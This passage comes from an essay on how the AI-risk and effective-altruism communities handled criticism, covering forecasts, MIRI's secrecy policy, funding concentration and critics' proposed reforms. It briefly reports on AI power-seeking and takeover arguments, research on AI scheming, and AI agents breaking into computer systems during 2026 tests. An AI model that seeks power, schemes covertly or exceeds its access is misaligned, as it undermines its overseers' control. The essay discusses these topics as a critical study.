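Carlsmith didn't move his estimate much towards the superforecasters'. He said their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on such long-range questions, and he had already allowed for thoughtful people being less worried than he was. Each reason is fair, but together they made low estimates alone unlikely to change his mind. A reader of his summary complained that the results deserved far more attention because they were an outside check on what many EA organisations considered the best use of their resources.

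The reviews don't settle whether AI should outrank other causes. If the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people alive today, one of the lower estimates, Aschenbrenner's 0.5%, would mean 40 million expected deaths, enough to put AI near the top of most lists of causes. The lowest estimate, 0.00002%, would mean 1,600. The ranking also depends on how much a given sum of money can reduce each risk, which Carlsmith's report didn't try to estimate.

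### Thorstad's objections

The lowest estimate came from David Thorstad, a philosopher who criticises EA's ideas in academic papers and on a blog. He isn't a complete outsider either. According to *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, an episode of the science and medicine podcast Bio(un)ethical, he teaches at Vanderbilt University and is affiliated with the Global Priorities Institute, which people close to EA founded at Oxford.

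Under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, one LessWrong commenter laughed at Thorstad's estimate and told the reviewers to practise calibration. Another replied that very low probabilities aren't wrong in principle, but also found some of the figures ridiculous. Thorstad's total is so low mainly because he gave 0.1% to the difficulty of alignment and 0.5% to humanity losing power. Raising both to 10% would still leave a total of about 0.04%, so a single careless entry doesn't explain the disagreement.

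Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges attempts to prove mathematically that AI systems will tend to seek power. A small example illustrates the idea behind such proofs. Suppose an agent can go left, to a single outcome, or right, to a junction that leads to any of three others. If we know nothing about the agent's goal, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so going right is the better choice three times out of four. Keeping options open is a kind of power, so most goals seem to favour power. Thorstad raises five challenges to such theorems and shows how they apply to a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares and a 2021 model by Alexander Turner and colleagues.

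In comments on Carlsmith's report, he argued that it is almost trivially true that more power would help an agent achieve its goals, even if the agent is a toddler or a toad. It doesn't follow that the agent will actually try to disempower humanity, because trying has downsides and may fail. A defender can reply that a toddler would be bound to fail, while a system far more capable than people might not. That is a good reply, but it makes the argument depend on what real systems can do and what goals training gives them, rather than on mathematics.

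*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) looked for evidence on these points and judged it concerning but inconclusive. It found many systems that exploited loopholes in their instructions, but no public example of misaligned power-seeking. However, the review was published before AI agents broke into real computer systems during tests in 2026.

### Forums, private documents and journals

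Thorstad was unusual in using academic papers to work through the arguments. Much of the discussion took place on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Celia Ford's late 2025 article in the online AI publication Transformer, describes what the field gained and lost by this. Ford discloses that Transformer's primary funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. She also reports that Coefficient had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Coefficient was evidently willing to fund a publication that criticised its own field, but the arrangement also shows how hard it is to find a well-informed critic with no link to its money.

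Speed is the main reason for using forums. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a very long time when new models keep appearing. Someone who expects human-level AI within two years will be reluctant to spend several months satisfying reviewers. Ford also grants that forum discussions have a speed, detail and good faith rarely found in traditional venues. Anyone can read them, while journals usually keep referee reports secret.

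Peer review in machine learning is in a poor state. The work is unpaid and difficult, and so many reviewers have handed it to ChatGPT that a major conference, ICML, issued a statement condemning the practice. Researchers throughout machine learning now post papers before anyone has reviewed them, so AI safety researchers aren't unusual in bypassing journals.

The larger difference is in who reads the work afterwards. A journal editor can send a paper to somebody who would never have picked it up, whereas critics on a forum choose what they read. The Alignment Forum narrows the group further because new members must earn the trust of existing ones, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, wrote in 2023 that researchers outside universities gave three reasons for not publishing in the usual venues. They were too busy, they didn't know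 how to write such papers, and everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. By giving the last reason, they conceded most of what the critics, and many of the experts interviewed for FAR.AI, say about insularity.

*Disciplined iconoclasm*, a forum post from November 2025, urges the movement to publish more on AI in academic journals, where authors have to meet objections from experts who don't share their outlook. A commenter replied that most of the ten most-published authors on global catastrophic risk have some connection with EA, and that he had about ten publications related to AI himself. The post's author answered that such papers usually assume some probability that human-level AI will arrive, and don't examine the technical obstacles that might stop language models from getting that far. A long list of peer-reviewed papers about the consequences of a claim can therefore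 hide the fact that the claim itself hasn't been reviewed.

Private documents are harder to defend, though people have ordinary reasons for them. A draft that only ten colleagues will see can be rough, and its author can be candid about other people's work. But outsiders can't answer an argument they haven't seen. In Garfinkel's question session, a participant described a period around 2016 when people pored over brief, cryptic remarks they had heard third-hand from some supposed authority. At one point the rumour was that "people at OpenAI" expected advanced AI soon, and nobody could say which people or how soon. Conversations like this can give a claim more weight than it would have if somebody had to write it down under their own name.

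Internal review at AI companies, by contrast, works against claims about risk. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that staff there faced a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Another former employee described lawyers and communications staff searching papers for anything unflattering. As safety research moved into companies, outsiders may therefore have seen too little of the evidence for AI risk.

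### MIRI's decision not to publish

In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Soares, then its executive director, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

One reason was a fear of helping the wrong projects. MIRI was trying to make vague ideas about alignment precise, and Soares couldn't predict what else those ideas might lead to. He thought an alignment result like interval arithmetic, which tracks the rounding error in a calculation without making it faster, would be safe to share. But a result like probability theory, which eventually helped people invent modern image recognition, might bring dangerous AI closer. Because it is hard to tell in advance which kind of result an idea will lead to, he favoured long delays before sharing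 results.

He also said that secrecy helped people think. Researchers had been shying away from ideas that might be dangerous, and they reported thinking more broadly at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing. And he doubted that outsiders were missing much, because the work was half-formed and he kept meeting readers of MIRI's papers who had deeply misunderstood its motives. This last reason resembles Vaughan's fidelity model applied to research, since MIRI preferred to wait until it had work that others could pass on without distorting it.

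Soares admitted that the policy would make it harder to collaborate with outside researchers on the same problems, which he considered a real drawback. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, as saying that the step was useful, if only because others could observe the consequences. OpenAI had already stated in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

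In 2019 most of MIRI's work was still not public. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on the research directions that its leaders had been most excited about, and MIRI (2020) quoted Soares as saying that these had "largely failed". MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) said that the institute was scaling those directions back, though it published some other theoretical work that year. In 2021 and 2022 MIRI wrote up many of its background views for other people, and from 2023 it turned to policy and public communication. Its account of that change doesn't discuss the nondisclosure policy, which presumably mattered much less once MIRI had given up on most of the research the policy protected.

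The result of Clark's experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effects of secrecy. Ambitious theoretical research often fails even when it is done openly, and nobody knows whether outside mathematicians would have spotted the dead end sooner.

The policy covered technical results, so anyone could still examine the general case for AI risk, which was public online. But it made MIRI hard to assess. The institute had projected a 2020 budget of $6.4 million to $7.4 million, and donors outside its circle had to take the quality of the unpublished work largely on trust. MIRI later became known for extreme pessimism about solving alignment in time. To the extent that this pessimism came from its own failed attempts, other researchers couldn't check how good those attempts had been.

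### A field that reviews itself

In a 2024 article in First Monday, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues treated AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They described how it works at four sites: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. The article opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and reads papers other members have posted about making those models safer. At every stage the student learns from people who share the same starting assumptions.

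The researchers argue that these practices reinforce one another. For example, a forecast can make a research agenda look urgent, and the next forecast can draw on the resulting papers. This could plausibly explain how a claim gained authority without being reviewed by skeptics. But a qualitative study of four sites can't show how often that happened, and the researchers deliberately left parallel communities such as AI ethics for others to study in depth. Most academic specialities also train their own students and review their own papers, so showing that AI safety was more closed would require a comparison.

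Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) argued that research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend, risks repeating the faults of attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Those faults include relying on anecdotes, describing behaviour in human terms without justification and lacking a clear theory to test. Ape trainers reported striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he concluded that Nim had mostly been imitating and responding to his trainers.

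Summerfield and his co-authors connect these faults to the community. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they write that a "small set of overlapping authors" from a tight-knit group wrote most of the papers making these claims, and that people who are already worried may read too much into odd behaviour. They add that most of these researchers are motivated by genuine concern, and they want the research improved rather than abandoned. Summerfield and several of his co-authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous behaviour, so the criticism came from people with good access to the field.

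The comparison with the chimpanzee studies is only partly useful. Those studies went unchecked for a long time because few laboratories had a chimpanzee, whereas other researchers can rerun a scheming experiment in an afternoon if the model is openly available. If a company hasn't released the model, they depend on the company, much as critics in the 1970s depended on the trainers' tapes.

### Scientists from outside the community

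For most of this history, the AI risk community would have struggled to get its claims reviewed at universities, because few academics were willing to read them. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about somebody trying to recruit them to a religion. It didn't help that the arguments appeared on LessWrong next to posts on transhumanism and genetic enhancement.

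In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning, said publicly that they took the danger from AI seriously. They then joined the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of other scientists and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. MIRI thought Hinton's and Bengio's public statements were pivotal in making the subject respectable. Both men had established their reputations long before the AI risk community had money or influence to offer, so deference to its leaders is a poor explanation of their views. After 2023, it was no longer reasonable to say that only insiders found the concern credible.

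Signing the statement endorsed its conclusion but didn't amount to a review of the arguments. The statement calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability or account of how extinction would happen, and it doesn't rank AI above other risks. Someone who put the risk at 1% and expected AI to advance gradually could have signed it honestly. It supports the view that AI could cause a catastrophe, but adds little support for a sudden takeover and none for the claim that AI should take priority over other risks. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, remained unconvinced, so even the most senior outside experts were divided.

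Academics in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination and have their own conferences, may be best placed to review these claims from a different starting point. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers from the two main ethics conferences with those of 1,780 safety papers. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harms that have already happened, while safety papers dealt more with what future systems might do. But the two groups shared many concerns, including transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

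Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways the groups deal with each other. The groups can try to discredit one another, refuse to engage, share venues while talking past each other, or set out their disagreements and work together on shared problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend the last, through problems that both sides already study, and leave to others the harder job of connecting the communities and their values. Overlapping topics don't show that either side has examined the other's central claims, because two groups can study transparency for years without discussing whether AI might take over.

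Differences in how the fields publish also complicated their search. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to AI safety, so they collected many of the safety papers from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. They left out blog posts, which usually lack the catalogue information such a study needs, so an argument that had appeared only on LessWrong wasn't counted.

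## How internal critics were treated and what they asked for

People inside the AI risk community knew its arguments, so they were better placed than most academics to find flaws in them. But many depended on grants from people whose ideas they would be criticising. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the paper in which Cremer and Kemp argued that a narrow set of values dominates existential risk research.

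### The dispute over "Democratising Risk"

Cremer and Kemp released the paper in December 2021, and Cremer announced it on the EA Forum with an account of how hard it had been to publish. It was the 28th version, and more than 20 people had reviewed the paper, about half of whom the pair had chosen because they were likely to be sceptical. They had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" over the work. They had argued with people about whether to publish it, whether funders would turn against them and their institutions, and whether the authors they criticised would be upset.

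By Cremer's account, many members judged the paper on its arguments and improved it. Others accused her and Kemp of poor scholarship or bad intentions. Some said the critique was wrong because the community was already diverse and welcomed criticism, then tried to stop its publication, largely for fear of offending funders. Senior scholars told Cremer and Kemp privately that people who criticised central figures could lose their funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp didn't know whether this fear was justified.

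Several funders replied under the post. MacAskill said he was sorry that people had discouraged the pair, and offered to fund in-depth critical work on EA and longtermism. A grantmaker called Nick said such criticism wouldn't count against anyone in his decisions. He was very probably Nick Beckstead, who later ran FTX's grantmaking. Someone replying on behalf of Open Philanthropy said that whoever had warned them about funders "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and that discouraging work like this could do substantial harm. The head of EA Funds, which includes the Long-Term Future Fund, was also interested in paying for critiques.

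The paper, the post and these replies are public, but the evidence of attempts to stop publication is mainly Cremer and Kemp's word. They withheld names to protect people's privacy, so nobody else can check whether "tried to prevent" meant a threat, an instruction or strongly worded advice. *Doing EA Better*, which was published anonymously, adds that the affair caused significant conflict at Kemp's institute in Cambridge for much of 2021, but it gives no source. People feared that funders would retaliate, but nothing in Cremer's account shows that they did. She said in the comments that the senior scholars had given her no convincing reason to expect retaliation, and that her own dealings with Open Philanthropy suggested the opposite.

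This largely clears the funders, but Cremer also complained that people with influence over junior researchers' jobs and grants believed funders would retaliate, and acted on that belief. Even an entirely tolerant funder can have this effect if enough managers misjudge what it wants. Public assurances are an easy way to correct this mistake, and they would have helped more if they had come before the paper reached its twenty-eighth version.

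The resistance could also have been a reaction to the paper's quality, which Rubi and others criticised once it was out. Cremer answered that all the reviewers she approached had been critical, but that only EAs upset by the paper had called it unrigorous or not "loving enough". Even if that is true, those reviewers could still have been right about the paper's faults.

Some readers later asked whether the objections were really about Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist who had become one of the movement's harshest critics. Posting as CarlaZoeC, Cremer replied that Torres and Kemp had written a very early draft, which she first saw in December 2020 and thought needed major rewriting in tone and content. She said that she and Kemp parted from Torres because they wanted a different kind of paper, and because Torres had already published much of the draft as a short book. She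 admitted that they also did so because EA readers would discount anything with Torres's name on it. But she said that the people who objected to publication didn't know Torres had helped write the draft, so this couldn't explain their reaction.

In the same comment, she wrote that EAs had been kind to her since the paper came out and that she hoped this would encourage others to speak up. Her account is useful evidence because she was the one who had complained. It suggests the pressure was greatest in private, before publication, when other people could still imagine the consequences.

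In January 2023, Cremer told the story to a general audience in a Vox essay, *How effective altruists ignored risk*. She described existential risk research as a field that effective altruists funded, staffed and drove, and said that disagreeing with its core assumptions had become exhausting. She also objected to the movement bypassing institutional safeguards against favouritism and bias to advance its ideas. She argued that this approach works but sooner or later reduces rigour and fairness.

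### Anonymity and fear for funding

*Doing EA Better* argued that many more critics were keeping quiet. Grantmakers and researchers often knew one another socially, and the paper said that if someone admitted to heretical views in one grant application, the next funder would probably hear about it. It accepted that prominent funders were sincere when they promised to be open-minded, but noted that few deep critiques won grants. It also said that grantmakers had publicly dismissed scientific work because the scientists weren't value-aligned enough.

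Someone can have good reason to stay silent even if the funders' promises are mostly reliable. Suppose a researcher who lives on a $60,000 grant sees a 10% chance that a critical essay would lose them the next grant. The expected loss is $6,000, while the essay pays nothing and mostly benefits other people if it is right.

Halstead, who had been praised for criticizing EA's spending, thought the group's evidence was circular. Its examples of people who needed a pseudonym were its own post and another essay whose author had chosen to use one. He hadn't seen evidence that critics suffered, and he named some who had done well. EAs had rewarded Aschenbrenner, then a teenager, for a critique of their views on economic growth. A recent post arguing that financial markets didn't expect transformative AI soon had also been well received, although Halstead had never heard of its authors.

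The group answered that nobody can list the critiques that people were too afraid to publish, and that a well-known researcher with fairly orthodox views was badly placed to notice the fear. This is fair, but it leaves the size of the effect unknown, since a community where nobody was afraid would also have few suppressed critiques to show. An anonymous survey asking members what they had held back, and why, would be better evidence than either side offered. Fear of losing funding doesn't explain every pseudonym. One commenter who had used a pseudonym to criticise sexual relationships within the community said that spreading out the funding wouldn't have persuaded them to use their real name.

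80,000 Hours had already tried to draw out private criticism. In 2020 it interviewed people whose work it respected, offered them all anonymity, and asked about the movement's biggest flaws. One contributor complained of groupthink, saying that when a respected member changed their mind, many others followed quickly and more often than they should. So a central EA organisation was willing to publish a complaint about deference much like Cremer's. Because everyone was offered anonymity, the collection is weak evidence of how frightened people were.

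### Deep critiques and the forum's rules

The anonymous group expected a hostile reception, partly because a critique of the movement's basic assumptions or leading figures may imply that readers have devoted years to the wrong thing. It reported that critics learned to act deferential or stupid, to phrase objections as innocent questions, and to hedge constantly so that nobody would call them emotional or overconfident.

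When the group reposted this part of the essay separately, a commenter asked for one high-quality deep critique that the community had failed to consider properly. Another reader named the group's own main example, a 2022 essay called "The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest". Its pseudonymous author warned of the risks of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires like Bankman-Fried. The author entered it in the movement's criticism contest shortly before FTX collapsed, but it won no prize. Readers heavily downvoted a related comment that gave reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried, and its author eventually deleted it.

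The challenger thought the essay should have spent less time on conflicts of interest in general and said outright that crypto was bad. The other reader replied that it had said exactly that. The essay looks a little more impressive in hindsight than it should, because a contest with hundreds of entries was likely to contain a warning that came true. But any auditor would ask about conflicts of interest, so the judges didn't need special foresight to see that the subject mattered.

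Cremer and Kemp's paper is a weaker answer to the challenge. It drew more than 300 comments and prompt replies from funders, but Cremer and Kemp could still complain about what happened before publication and how little changed afterwards.

Several commenters suspected the group wanted EA to be more open only to criticism from the left. One asked whether EA should be equally receptive to Richard Hanania, a right-wing writer who had attacked it for being too "woke". Another said people in charities and academia had been much more defensive about criticism than the EAs they knew. The group had said EA's resistance to deep critiques was particularly strong, but it offered no comparison with other communities.

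The group also blamed the EA Forum's voting rules. By its account, established users' votes could count for 10 or even 16 times as much as other users' votes, and the forum hid comments whose score fell too low. A comment could score −5 after 15 votes if 13 people each added one point and two established users each took off nine. To readers, it would look as though ten people had disliked the comment and five had liked it. The group wanted one vote per person. It praised the forum for letting people rate their agreement with a comment separately from its quality.

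Weighted votes make it harder to swing a discussion with a batch of new accounts, but they also favour people who have already done well under the community's norms. *Doing EA Better* itself still reached a score of about 260 under this system.

The moderators could be strict about manners. When Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied to the group's criticisms, a commenter mockingly rewrote his reply as a series of brush-offs. The moderators, who had warned the commenter before, banned them for a month for attributing insulting statements to somebody who hadn't made them. The comment also made a serious point, that powerful people can get away with misunderstanding their subordinates, who have to work hard to understand them. It stayed on the site, and another user said months later that this idea had been useful.

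### The criticism contests

The movement did pay for criticism. In 2022 the EA Forum hosted a Criticism and Red Teaming Contest with $100,000 in prizes (a red team attacks its own side's plans to find weaknesses). The top prizes went to Alex Bates, for work on how GiveWell estimates the cost-effectiveness of charities, and to Jennifer Lin, for a review of Open Philanthropy's "biological anchors" report. To forecast when transformative AI would arrive, that report compared the computing power needed to train it with biological quantities, such as the computation done by a human brain.

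Bates's entries fit the anonymous group's idea of a shallow critique, since they accept that people should compare charities numerically, and they try to improve the method. Lin's entry is harder to classify because it is a technical review, but the forecast it examines bore on how urgently a major funder should treat AI.

FTX's Future Fund announced a more ambitious contest in September 2022. It published its own probabilities for several claims about AI, including the chance of catastrophe, and offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that moved those probabilities past stated thresholds. The design was unusually good because the funder committed in advance to what would count as changing its mind. FTX collapsed before anyone could win the large prizes.

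Open Philanthropy then ran the AI Worldviews Contest in 2023, for essays about when advanced AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Six winning entries shared $225,000. One of the two first prizes, worth $50,000 each, went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow for the post about financial markets that Halstead had mentioned. The post argued that people who expect to be much richer soon, or dead, have less reason to save, which should push interest rates up. Long-term rates were not high, so investors apparently expected neither outcome. The other first prize went to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect an AI's abilities to suddenly outpace its alignment.

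David Wheaton and Zach Freitas-Groff won second prizes of $37,500. Wheaton put the chance that training produces deceptive AI by default below 1%. Freitas-Groff, the blogger who had asked about AI outreach in 2017, estimated the risk of an AI takeover from the record of roughly comparable events. Michael Cohen and Alex Bates won $25,000 each. Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people probably doesn't pose an existential risk, and Bates argued that treating uncertainty properly puts more weight on futures with little risk.

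Most of these essays argued that advanced AI was less risky, or would arrive later, than many people in the community expected. If they were right, the case for putting AI ahead of other causes would be considerably weaker. They were therefore deep critiques, and the field's largest funder paid well for them. This is good evidence that people could get money for disagreeing about AI. It is much weaker evidence that they could get money for criticizing the funder's own power, which wasn't the subject of the contest.

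An essay can win a prize without changing how anyone spends money. Open Philanthropy kept spending heavily on AI, so any reassurance it took from the winning essays didn't end its interest. Rapid progress in AI may have outweighed the essays' arguments. A contest's effect would be much easier to judge if the funder published its estimates before and after, as the Future Fund's design implied.

### The reforms the critics proposed

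Cremer took up the funders' offer to support critical work by sending them a list of *EA Structural Reforms*, on which Kemp had commented. She separated the reforms she was fairly sure about, which she thought justified hiring somebody full-time, from those that needed more research. *Doing EA Better* later drew on the list. The main requests were:

- more funders, with each EA institution halving its reliance on EA money within five years
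- open decisions, including lists of funding sources, detailed reports of conflicts of interest in grants, and reasons for who got into the main conference
- legal, financial and social support for whistleblowers at EA organisations
- more outside scrutiny, with central conference talks by academics who disagree with EA and, more tentatively, full access for good journalists
- collective decisions about funding within five years

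Some of this is ordinary practice in large organisations, as Cremer pointed out, and even Halstead agreed that EA organisations should move closer to standard governance. The case for reporting conflicts of interest didn't depend on FTX. *Doing EA Better* reports that disclosures in 2019 showed that the Long-Term Future Fund had made several grants to its grantmakers' housemates and friends. The fund then promised stricter rules, but seems to have stopped publishing such disclosures after August that year.

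Whistleblower protection at charities would probably have done less about FTX than some people hoped, because it wouldn't have given anyone access to the exchange's accounts. Cremer, writing as CarlaZoeC, claimed only that her reforms would have lowered the risk. Someone who had heard a warning might have passed it on, and some organisations might then have refused FTX's money.

Finding more funders is harder. A commenter on Cremer's 2021 post asked who would break up a private foundation, and how. An institute can at least reduce its own dependence. To halve its EA funding, one that spends $2 million a year and gets 90% of it from EA sources would have to find $900,000 elsewhere or shrink. Cremer wanted institutes to have to persuade people outside the movement that their work was good. But such a target is hardest to meet in fields that few others will fund, and EA deliberately looks for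 those fields. AI safety now has more potential backers, though Transformer notes that AI's commercial potential demanded more resources than universities could supply. An institute that replaced EA money with an AI company's money would still have a conflict of interest, but with a different funder.

### Who should control the money

The proposal for collective funding decisions met the most resistance. The main objection was that the community doesn't own its donors' money. Most of Open Philanthropy's funds came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who can give their money to whomever they like, however members vote. Members could refuse their grants in protest, but that would mean asking perhaps hundreds of people to risk their livelihoods. Another commenter pointed out that a voting bloc can win without persuading anybody, while people have always been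 free to persuade donors with better arguments.

This refutes any claim that members have a right to the money, but donors might still be wise to share control of it voluntarily. Cremer's plan began with small experiments. *EA Structural Reforms* suggests trying different voting methods on small pots of money in a safe cause area, with a public exchange of arguments before each vote and proper weight given to experts. At the same time, random samples of members would evaluate the decisions of an existing grant committee. These evaluations would cost a funder very little and leave it in full control.

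The anonymous group also said it preferred randomly chosen assemblies for big strategic questions to having every member vote on everything, and it was interested in lotteries among grant proposals that pass a basic check. A lottery can't favour orthodox applicants, but it also discards whatever the grantmakers know about which of those proposals are better.

Someone would also have to decide who counts as a member. The group suggested combining signs of commitment, such as keeping a donation pledge for some years, working at an EA organisation or taking an active part in conferences. These tests would make the electorate harder to infiltrate, but they would also select for attachment to the movement, which resembles the value-alignment the group had criticised. Halstead added that the voters would still be unrepresentative of the world and would have a reason to keep newcomers out, since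 each one would dilute their votes. He proposed setting up a fund under members' control to see whether anyone gave to it, but said that he wouldn't and that he doubted Moskovitz would.

### What became of the proposals

Cremer met MacAskill to discuss her list, then emailed him about concrete next steps, including small trials of decentralised funding. She offered advice but thought EA should hire someone else to lead the work. By her account, he said he was busy and would pass it on to his team, and she never heard from them. She also says that after FTX collapsed, he wrote on Twitter that he had been wrong to give such measures low priority.

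Some later changes resemble what the critics wanted, although the collapse of FTX gave organisations other strong reasons to make them. In 2023 Effective Ventures, the charity that housed both CEA and 80,000 Hours, announced that it would turn its projects into independent organisations. EA Funds began separating from Open Philanthropy, whose staff had chaired two of its funds. CEA's Julia Wise and two colleagues from elsewhere in the movement formed a task force on reforms, including the handling of whistleblowers, but it could only advise. A California law in force since January 2026 protects employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but it does not cover a junior researcher at a charity who disagrees with a funder.

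Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and has been working with more donors. This makes the field less dependent on one couple's fortune. But the same staff still advise on much of the money, so an applicant they distrust may be no better off.

Members have gained control of very little of the money. Since 2023, EA Forum users have voted in an annual "donation election" on how to divide tens of thousands of dollars among charities, which is close to the small experiment Cremer had in mind. A pot of $50,000 would be about 0.02% of the $205 million that Coefficient Giving has committed to advanced AI.

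One of her more tentative ideas was a "counter foundation" to investigate EA and other philanthropy. It would be run by independent people and funded by its own donations, with a guaranteed minimum size that rose with EA's other spending. A publication like Transformer, which depends on Coefficient Giving, wouldn't meet that standard.

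## Whether the communication norms were the cause

Critics could be right that the AI risk community was insular but wrong that fidelity norms made it so. People who share an unusual worry, take money from the same donors and live near one another might talk mainly among themselves regardless of what CEA advised them about journalists.

Vaughan published his fidelity model in 2017, but EA Survey respondents were already more heavily male in 2014 than they are now, and the circle around MIRI had its own forum and vocabulary years before the model appeared. So the model didn't create a narrow community, though it may have helped to keep it narrow. The dates can't show much more than that, because AI risk organisations were cautious about outreach before anyone wrote the model down.

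### Money, housing and other rival causes

Money is the most obvious rival cause. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from a platform that funds AI safety projects, estimates what each major funder gave in 2025 and what it expected to give in 2026:

| Funder | 2025, $ million | 2026 (expected), $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
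| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders together | 17 | 53 |
| Coefficient's share of the total | 72% | 54% |

The estimates are rough. Some money appears twice, when one funder gives to another, and Coefficient's figures include some grants for work on other catastrophes. (Its 2025 total is far above the $205 million that Transformer reported for the period since January 2024, probably because Manifund counts a second fund and Coefficient often adds grants to its public list months later.)

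A common way to summarise concentration is to square each funder's share, add up the squares and divide 1 by the result. This gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration, about 1.8 for 2025 and 3 for 2026. Even 3 overstates how widely the funding is spread, because the same donors pay into several of these funds. Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, also provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Most of the rest came from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who has backed the field for many years.

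Most individual grantees had even less choice than the totals suggest. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* (2024), Todd estimated that organisations supported by Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation) often got 80% of their funding from it. He guessed that many of the groups it had stopped supporting could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), Jack Lewars recalls people asking in strategy meetings, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" Lewars advises wealthy donors and runs a small fund, and he acknowledges that he would gain if donors spread their money around. But people who ask that question will tend to conform even if nobody restricts what they say in public.

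Coefficient Giving, the main funder, accepts part of this. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) concedes that it and Good Ventures had become a "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy and that other donors could correct their blind spots. For example, Coefficient Giving had been slow to see that better AI models made technical safety research more worthwhile, and was glad that a smaller fund had recognized this first. It also said that some conservative groups that could contribute usefully to AI policy might not suit Good Ventures. Such a preference can keep people on the right out of the field even if the arguments reach them accurately.

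Housing and workplaces matter too. Researchers cluster in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and Transformer reported in late 2025 that some of them live with, work with and date only one another. Alex Altair, who had recently chosen people for a new research team, told the publication that hiring somebody he knows is much easier because he has to vet "a random person from the internet". Vetting strangers takes time whatever the communication norms are. The clustering may be increasing. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026 and is building a campus there for more than 200 people, according to Manifund.

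Self-selection would have produced some uniformity without any effort by organisers. For roughly a decade, anyone who joined had to be convinced by arguments about superintelligence that most of their colleagues found silly. Such people will probably have a lot in common, however they first heard the arguments. Academic stigma then made it harder for them to find work at universities. Government science agencies also had little interest in alignment research, as Transformer notes, so nonprofits turned to donors who were already worried about AI. Stigma therefore made the field more dependent on a few donors.

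Commercial secrecy can't explain the closed community that Cremer described in 2020, because DeepMind and OpenAI became much stricter about what staff could publish only around 2022, as they raced to sell products. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the review process influenced which projects people were willing to start, since nobody wants to spend months on a paper that the company won't clear.

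### What the norms allowed

Defenders can also point out that proponents of the fidelity model favoured academic credibility, long discussions and channels with feedback, all of which ought to expose an idea to correction. The arguments were also public, since anyone could buy *Superintelligence* or read LessWrong and the EA Forum online. A group that wanted to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to make these choices.

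Bostrom's book also had consequences that no insider controlled. Transformer's April 2026 article on why the movement needs "normies" says the book was part of the motivation for founding OpenAI. The article nevertheless argues that AI safety excluded the public "by design", and that for years the discussion took place among researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach. One reason it gives is the worry that public attention might set off a race to build superintelligence. That worry is about information hazards, which a fidelity norm does nothing to prevent. Critics therefore have a better case against the field's general reticence than against the fidelity norm.

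Critics can reply that reading about a subject is different from being allowed to take part. A stranger could follow every argument on LessWrong and still never get a job, a grant or an invitation to a conference. Organisers chose whom to have the long conversations with. If a reader of *Superintelligence* thought a sudden takeover was implausible, insiders decided whether that reader had found a flaw in the argument or missed a qualification.

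This way of thinking persists. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that there is "a huge epistemic gap" between people who think they are on the inside and everyone else. He is wary of public campaigns about extinction when he isn't confident that non-experts know enough to contribute productively. His other reasons for caution include a fear that a badly run popular movement would damage the experts' credibility. He may well be right about how little most people know, but his approach still requires someone to judge when a newcomer knows enough.

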